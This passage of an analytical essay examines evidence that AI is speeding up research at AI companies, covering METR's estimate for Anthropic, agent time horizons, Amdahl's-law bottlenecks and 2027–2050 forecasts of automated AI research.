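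METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main evidence METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in its report on the Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Measuring only released models therefore misses part of the acceleration.

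Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

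Even if the pace did double, that wouldn't show that agents were doing research by themselves. METR thinks AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but Anthropic's staff said it did so mainly by assisting people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested such contributions could come soon.

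In the notes project, this kind of assistance might let a researcher test in one week what used to take her two. She would still pick the comparison and decide whether to believe the four-point gain. Her output would double and her human direction ratio would fall, even though no agent had taken over the project.

The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may also overstate how much the models improved at research. A company could double its pace of progress on coding benchmarks while its models improved much more slowly at choosing experiments. METR lists this among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with the possibility that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. The estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks is already speeding up progress again.

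### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on removed material.

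Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speedup would give competitors a roadmap and make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping its methods from competitors, and McCandlish himself calls the information commercially sensitive.

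Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Its findings are more credible because, as Zvi points out, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and was persuaded by the internal data. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, so another team with the same access might have reached a somewhat different number.

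KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August and found that the public version understated how much the company's AI development was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

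### How much of the gain came from AI

The 80% share is less certain than the doubling itself. METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by increasing its training compute faster than before. But companies also use compute to test ideas, such as the thousands of attempts in the notes project. A company with more of this R&D compute can run more experiments even if its researchers and agents are no better.

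Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. The effects of spending and AI are hard to separate because part of an AI company's research spending pays for running its own agents.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works through the part of this argument that concerns computing. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more R&D compute to test them. He uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack:

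software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work by both people and AI. If AI doubles labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its R&D compute, progress doubles. Dividing the credit according to the exponents gives labor 55% of that gain and compute 45%. If the 80% that METR credits to AI came from AI labor and compute together, AI labor's own share would be 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%. Tadepalli also concludes that the share is below half, and he says his conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

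Whether 80% or 44% is the better figure depends on why Anthropic bought the compute. If it bought the compute because AI had produced more experiments worth running, neither increase would have happened without AI, and 80% is fairer. If a fast-growing company would have bought the compute anyway, 44% is fairer. Neither figure measures human direction, because a team that runs twice as many experiments on twice as many computers still needs somebody to choose the experiments.

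AI's share also seems to have grown over the year. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, to human research. The people responsible confirmed in interviews with Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. If both accounts are right, people made the discoveries behind one large jump, and the stronger models that followed helped them look for the next one faster.

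### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index appears to give AI a larger role than METR does. It estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. A model that reads the record of a project could easily underrate the human share, because a researcher may have made the most important decision in an unrecorded conversation.

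The index and METR's finding can both be right. Suppose an agent leads 26 of the 100 hours of work in the notes project, building the test environment and repairing it when it breaks. Those hours save the researcher most of a week, but they aren't a highly significant contribution to the result, because another competent engineer would have built much the same environment. If the agent had spent two hours finding the right question, it would have led only 2% of the work but contributed much more to the result.

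The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is still striking. Even if the ratings are too generous to Claude, the same bias was probably present in February, so it can't easily explain the whole increase. A better index would report each step of research separately, because an increase from 26% to 50% would matter much more if agents had begun to choose the experiments than if they had taken over the remaining engineering.

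Employees' own estimates are higher still. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In Greenblatt's equation, 12 times as much labor would make progress 3.9 times as fast even without more compute, which is above the range METR considers likely.

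METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person needn't speed up the whole company. Someone who now writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. METR (2026) had already criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

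Anthropic also asked 18 researchers whether a model could replace a colleague, which is closer to asking about high agency. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that one of them thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. None thought this was possible with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall if the researchers discussed the question further. Even at face value, the answers concern an entry-level researcher, who usually works on a question that someone more senior has chosen.

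### Sixteen minutes and a work week

Records of what happened when researchers gave agents real tasks are better evidence than polls. In September, OpenAI published its agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths for each month from January to July. In November, it extended the series and revised its method. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, covering only one period.

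Naam uses these data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concludes that benchmarks and the forecasts built on them badly overstate what agents can do in real research. On METR's new task suite, by contrast, the best models have a time horizon of about a work week.

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different success rates, because the work-week figure is for 50% success. In METR's earlier results, models' 80% horizons were 10% to 19% of their 50% horizons. If that still holds, a 40-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to roughly four to eight hours at 80%. Naam's comparison allows for this by using an 80% horizon derived from benchmark scores, which is almost nine hours, or 33 times OpenAI's internal figure.

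Expert speed probably explains most of the remaining gap. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a newcomer, and on METR's own software, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer nine hours would take a maintainer about 30 to 105 minutes. Naam accepts that expertise could explain up to a tenfold gap but points out that a 33-fold gap is considerably larger.

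Faulty tasks can also greatly shorten the measured horizon. Suppose 10% of requests are impossible to complete, because the researcher left out something essential, the task has no solution, or a tool the agent needs is broken. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must then succeed on 89% of the possible ones. Under Toby Ord's model of a constant failure rate, this cuts the measured 80% horizon almost in half but reduces the 50% horizon by only 15%. If 20% of requests were impossible, the 80% horizon would be zero, however good the agent was.

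Benchmark designers remove such tasks when they find them, but the tasks remain in a company's logs. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for unclear requests, unsolvable tasks and tool errors, so these explain the rest of the gap at OpenAI only if that allowance is too small. Converting benchmark scores into a time horizon adds further error. Under Naam's rule, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the capabilities index, so overestimating a model's ability by five points would double its estimated horizon.

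It isn't obvious that a company should excuse agents for all these failures. A broken tool is an engineering problem that better software would fix without a better model. If a task has no solution, an agent that says so has done well, and the records should count that as a success. But handling unclear requests is part of high agency, and excusing an agent's failures there would leave that part out. A good researcher asked to "look into the notes problem" finds out what prompted the request, either by asking the manager or by reading the logs.

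### How much help the successful tasks needed

In OpenAI's September data, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a researcher four to eight hours. By October, agents were completing 35% of tasks of that length. If the October figure counts successes the same way, and people were still intervening as often, agents were completing fewer than 18% of these tasks unaided.

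A count of interventions doesn't show how much help the agents needed. If a researcher spends ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour task, that adds 0.03 to the human direction ratio, while two hours would add 0.33. Even a short intervention may have been decisive, such as telling the agent that its four-point gain came from a leaked answer. OpenAI could publish both how much time people spent and what they changed, and the changes would be more informative about judgment.

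An agent with a low success rate can still save a company a lot of work. Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes on each six-hour task she gives an agent, including checking the result, and the agent succeeds 35% of the time. Each attempt yields an average of 2.1 hours of finished work, so the human direction ratio is 0.12. If checking is difficult and she spends an hour on each attempt, the ratio is 0.48.

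A researcher can give agents ten tasks, keep the three or four results that worked and discard the rest, as long as she can quickly tell which ones worked. This is how Anthropic could have doubled its pace with agents that mostly assist, and how OpenAI could benefit from agents that succeed reliably only on tasks of about 16 minutes. Naam is right that an agent with this record can't run a research program, but a company can gain a great deal before agents can reliably work alone for long, which is what he measures.

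The ratio is higher for a whole project than for its tasks. OpenAI's records cover the work that researchers chose to hand over, which was probably the work they expected agents to manage. One researcher decided that the notes problem was worth solving before she wrote any request, so no task's success rate includes the hours she spent deciding.

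## What the remaining human share does to speed, and to forecasts

The hours a researcher spends deciding matter more as the rest of the work gets faster. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 20 go into choosing the question, checking the results and deciding what to do next. If agents take over the other 80 hours of work and do that work ten times as fast, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, so it gets done only about 3.6 times as fast.

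### The bottleneck rule

Let h be the share of the original working time that stays human, and let the rest run s times as fast. A project that used to take 1 unit of time now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so

overall speed = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches 1/h. With h = 0.2, the speed can't exceed 5. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the part of a program that has to run one step at a time.

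| Human share | Agents 10 times as fast | Agents 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If people keep a fifth of the work (h = 0.2), raising the agents' speed s from 10 to 100 makes the project only 35% faster. Halving the human share does more. With h = 0.1 and s = 10, the overall speed is 5.3, which a project with h = 0.2 couldn't reach even with infinitely fast agents.

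Applied in reverse, the rule means that if AI makes a team twice as productive, people can be doing at most half of the original work. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, so at most 60% of the original work is still human. This is only an opinion poll, but the result is compatible with people still doing a large share of the work.

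The formula describes a single project whose steps run one at a time. In practice, a researcher can start a second project while agents work on the first. If each project needs 20 hours of her time, she can direct five in 100 hours, even if the agents are no faster than she is. Her output then reaches the limit of 1/h immediately, although each project still takes as long as before. Many people already work like this. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16. Someone who keeps 16 agents busy can give each about 6% of her time.

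Running projects side by side doesn't help when each depends on the result of the last. A company can pitch to a hundred hospitals at once, but if a sale takes six months and the hospital's committee spends four of them deciding, no agent can make that sale more than 1.5 times as fast. AI research is also sequential, because researchers need to see how one model turned out before they settle the design of the next.

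### Weak links

Economists apply the same reasoning to whole economies and call it the "weak links" argument. Charles Jones of Stanford used it in 2011 to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others. A factory produces little if its electricity keeps failing, however good its machines are. Similarly, a thousand excellent pitches can't make up for having nobody to sign the contract.

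How much a weak link matters depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Economists often describe this with the formula

output = (h × H^ρ + (1 − h) × A^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here H is the amount of human work and A is the amount of agent work, both starting at 1, and ρ (rho) measures how well they substitute for each other. Setting H = 1, A = s and ρ = −1 gives the bottleneck rule exactly. The table shows what other values would mean if h is 0.2.

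| How well agents' work replaces human work | Output with 10 times the agent work | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 8.2 | 800 |
| Fairly well (ρ close to 0) | 6.3 | 251 |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Not at all (ρ very negative) | 1 | 1 |

People who agree that a fifth of the work will stay human can therefore still disagree greatly about the consequences. An agent can sometimes make up for poor judgment by trying more options. If it can't tell which of ten ideas is best, it can test all ten, as long as the tests take few resources and somebody can read the results. But it can't send ten contradictory offers to one hospital to see which works.

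The main objection to the weak-links argument is that companies reorganize their work around whatever is slow. If a manager spends half an hour reading each sales contract, the company can have a lawyer approve one standard contract and let agents fill in only the hospital's name and the number of nurses. The human time per sale then falls to almost nothing without any improvement in the agents. On this view, h depends on how people arrange the work, and it shrinks once someone has a good reason to shrink it.

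### What happened in software

Software is the best place to check this, because companies have given agents so much of the coding and records show what happened at each later step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mid-sized company that set out in mid-2025 to double the number of pull requests its engineers merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, each developer was merging 2.09 times as many as before the company set its target.

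If the review process had not changed, colleagues would have needed more than twice as much time for it. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about coding tools, cites the study as showing that the load on each reviewer roughly doubled and that automated review overtook human review. The share of changes that engineers merged and the share they later reversed both held steady. So the company reorganized the work, as the objection predicts, and at first saw no loss of quality.

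This is less impressive because engineers who know that their employer counts pull requests can split the same work into more of them. A steady reversal rate also reflects only the mistakes that people notice, and they are less likely to notice mistakes when they read less of the code. Vaughan similarly argues that review statistics no longer mean what they used to.

Using records from over 100,000 developers on GitHub, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang compared three generations of AI coding tools and followed the work through to finished software. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026) reports that autonomous agents produced 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. MIT Sloan's September article on the research, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports up to 180% more coding activity and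 30% more releases, with no matching rise in downloads. The two accounts probably use different measures of coding, or different versions of the results, but in both, releases rose far less than coding did.

If we treat the rise in coding as s in the bottleneck rule and the rise in releases as the overall speed, Hyrax's numbers imply that 81% of the work of producing a release didn't get faster, and MIT Sloan's imply 64%. In a blog post applying Amdahl's law to programming, Dubach estimates that writing code is 25% to 35% of software development, which leaves 65% to 75% for everything else. These estimates are surprisingly close, given that lines of code are a poor measure of work and agents may write more of them than they need.

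Hyrax concludes that review is the bottleneck. That may be right, but the numbers would look the same if developers had run out of things worth releasing. The flat downloads fit this second explanation better, because faster review would get more software released without making anybody want it. If the second explanation is right, the bottleneck is finding a worthwhile goal, and automating review won't help much.

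The two studies are compatible because they measure output at different stages. A company can double the number of changes it merges while its customers get only slightly more new software. He et al. show that the human share of one step can shrink within a year, but not that the whole job has sped up by the same amount.

### Whether human direction becomes more valuable

If direction is the bottleneck, the people who supply it should be able to charge more. Suppose a customer will pay $10,000 for a project that needs 20 hours of direction and 80 hours of execution. At $100 an hour, execution costs $8,000, which leaves $2,000 for direction, or $100 an hour. If agents cut the cost of execution to $400, that leaves $9,600, and direction could earn $480 an hour. This is the economic argument behind Osmani's claim that drive becomes the scarce input.

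It depends on the direction being hard to find. If thousands of people can direct agents equally well, they will undercut one another until the customer pays perhaps $2,400 and an hour of direction earns $100 again. When execution is cheap, people who make unusually good choices therefore earn more, while everyone else has to pass the savings on to their customers.

Rudolf Laine, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks even unusually talented people will lose this advantage. He starts by observing that talent is surprisingly hard to buy. Blue Origin began two years before SpaceX and had more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX overtook it. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. Talent is hard to buy because it is rare, because buyers can't recognize it unless they have some themselves, and because the best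 people often care more about their own projects than about pay.

An AI system with the same talent would remove all three difficulties. A company could run as many copies as it could pay for, a buyer would need to identify a good one only once, and the copies would work on whatever they were given. Laine imagines venture capital funds paying for hundreds of start-ups run entirely by AI, without looking for founders. In the example above, if a copy could direct the project for $5 an hour in computing costs, nobody would pay a person $480 unless she was better or the customer wanted a human. The scarce resources would then be those that copying doesn't supply, such as money and computing power.

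Copies have a weakness that Laine's argument omits. If a hundred founders each have an independent 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. But a hundred copies of one AI may all overlook the same problem, in which case a hundred attempts are little more likely to succeed than one. A fund could reduce this risk by using several different models and giving them different instructions, but then finding one outstanding AI and copying it would no longer be enough.

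Laine's argument is also conditional on AI doing nearly all paid work better, faster or more cheaply than people. He thinks entrepreneurs could keep succeeding for a long time by providing agency and direction if AI stayed mostly a tool, but he considers that a narrow possibility. He also expects politics to change less than other routes to success, because most voters probably want a human in office.

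Both sides could be right at different times, if good direction grows more valuable until AI can supply it and then quickly loses value. People still supply most of it at OpenAI. According to iXBT, staff there said that people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pre-training researchers had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that it had suggested important ones. Another claimed to be better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

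### From a work week to a work year

The simplest forecast extends METR's trend. If the best agents now have a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours, that horizon has to grow fiftyfold to reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50) would take about 20 months, so agents would reach 2,000 hours in July 2028.

The date depends heavily on which period sets the pace. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gave several doubling times.

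| Trend used | Doubling time | 2,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | April 2028 |
| Reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2028 |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | November 2028 |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | December 2029 |

Recent progress has been closer to the faster trends. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculates that the 2019–2025 trend would have put the best horizon a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The best horizon is already around twice that, although METR has since changed its tasks. The same employee's forecasts for software engineering looked much too conservative a month later.

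However, these dates are for 50% success on checkable tasks. If the 80% horizon stays at 10% to 19% of the 50% horizon, it would be 200 to 380 hours on those dates, or five to ten weeks of a newcomer's work.

Naam would start the calculation much lower, from his 16-minute estimate for real tasks at OpenAI. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 13 doublings, which at METR's pace would happen in the second half of 2030. Even such a large disagreement about what agents can do today therefore moves the date by only about two years. His more damaging claim is that this real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the extrapolation doesn't give a date for real work.

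### Why one group of forecasters moved to 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have largely stopped basing their forecasts on time horizons. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were saying in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

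They preferred to extrapolate uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 is no help, so they subtracted 1 and estimated how quickly the remainder doubles. With each doubling, an uplift of 2 would grow to 3, then 5, then 9. But under the bottleneck rule, an uplift of 9 requires people to do less than 11% of the original work. Extending the curve therefore assumes that the human share will keep falling, which is much of what the forecast is meant to establish.

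In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. AI reaches it when an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027, as long as nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

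Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. They take this to mean that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They then forecast the arrival date in several ways. The main model simulates many possible futures, and they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. The median arrival date in those runs was February 2027. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because progress in those runs was growing more slowly. Simpler methods also gave later dates. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of their uplift gave mid-2028.

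These methods can all be wrong together, since most rely on data from one company, much of it not public. Keeping the rare runs that match a surprise also assumes the model was right about everything except its starting numbers. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out why the model was wrong, published quickly, and may have made errors.

The forecast is most vulnerable on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments. In the typical run that the forecasters kept, AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. But METR's staff scored AI-designed evaluations that autumn and found none of them useful, and OpenAI's researchers still think they choose better than their agents do. Those tests are small, and a median researcher might not design an evaluation that METR would run either. But if AI's taste is worse than the model assumes, something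 else must be causing the speedup, and it may not grow in the same way.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario their group published in 2025. Naam calculates that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks agents can handle by a factor of more than 100. If both are right, AI has sped up research earlier than in the scenario, with agents that are far less able to work alone. That fits with what Anthropic's staff told METR, which is that agents mostly assist them. It also makes the speedup weak evidence for a forecast that AI will do research without people.

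METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. The potential bottlenecks it lists, as Zvi quotes them, are algorithmic progress, data, and computing for training and experiments, but not the time people need to choose and check. That time will matter more as automation gets closer to complete. If AI did 95% of the research, the 5% left to people would limit the speedup to 20-fold. At 99%, the limit would be 100-fold.

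Zvi also thinks the new forecasts go somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

### What each forecast needs agents to do

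In its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI set a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target isn't a forecast, and a system could meet it without being a superhuman researcher. An automated researcher could carry out long projects while people still choose the company's priorities, as OpenAI's staff do now. OpenAI also says its reporting on AI-driven research shouldn't be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.

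The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The definition is demanding because the AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

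Karpathy's decade, counted from October 2025, was for something less demanding, an agent that works like an ordinary employee or intern.

The table compares these forecasts with the six conditions for automating high agency. "Not needed" means the forecast could come true even if that condition is not met.

| Forecast | Finishes long work | Judges without quick feedback | Finds worthwhile goals | Keeps its goal and learns | Has authority to act | Human share too small to matter |
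|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, extended to July 2028 | Half the time | Not needed | Not needed | Partly | Not needed | Not needed |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher, 2027 | In AI research | In AI research | In AI research | In AI research | Inside one company | In AI research |
| OpenAI's target, March 2028 | In AI research | In AI research | Not needed | In AI research | Partly | Not needed |
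| Karpathy in 2025, about 2035 | Yes | Partly | Not needed | Yes | Partly | Not needed |
| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, 2050 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Only if people allow it |

The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because the first covers one occupation and the second covers all of them. An AI company could automate its own research long before anyone automated a job like hospital sales, where feedback is much slower.

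That explanation doesn't cover the forecast for all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition. They expect automated research to speed up progress so much that the remaining occupations follow quickly. For that to happen, AI researchers would have to work out how to train judgment where feedback is slow, and do so faster than the feedback arrives.

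The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic, so its members may since have moved to earlier dates. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But those benchmarks mostly test checkable work, and nobody disputes that progress there has been fast. An expert who expects customers, committees and slow feedback to hold back most occupations could accept every benchmark result and still choose a date decades away.
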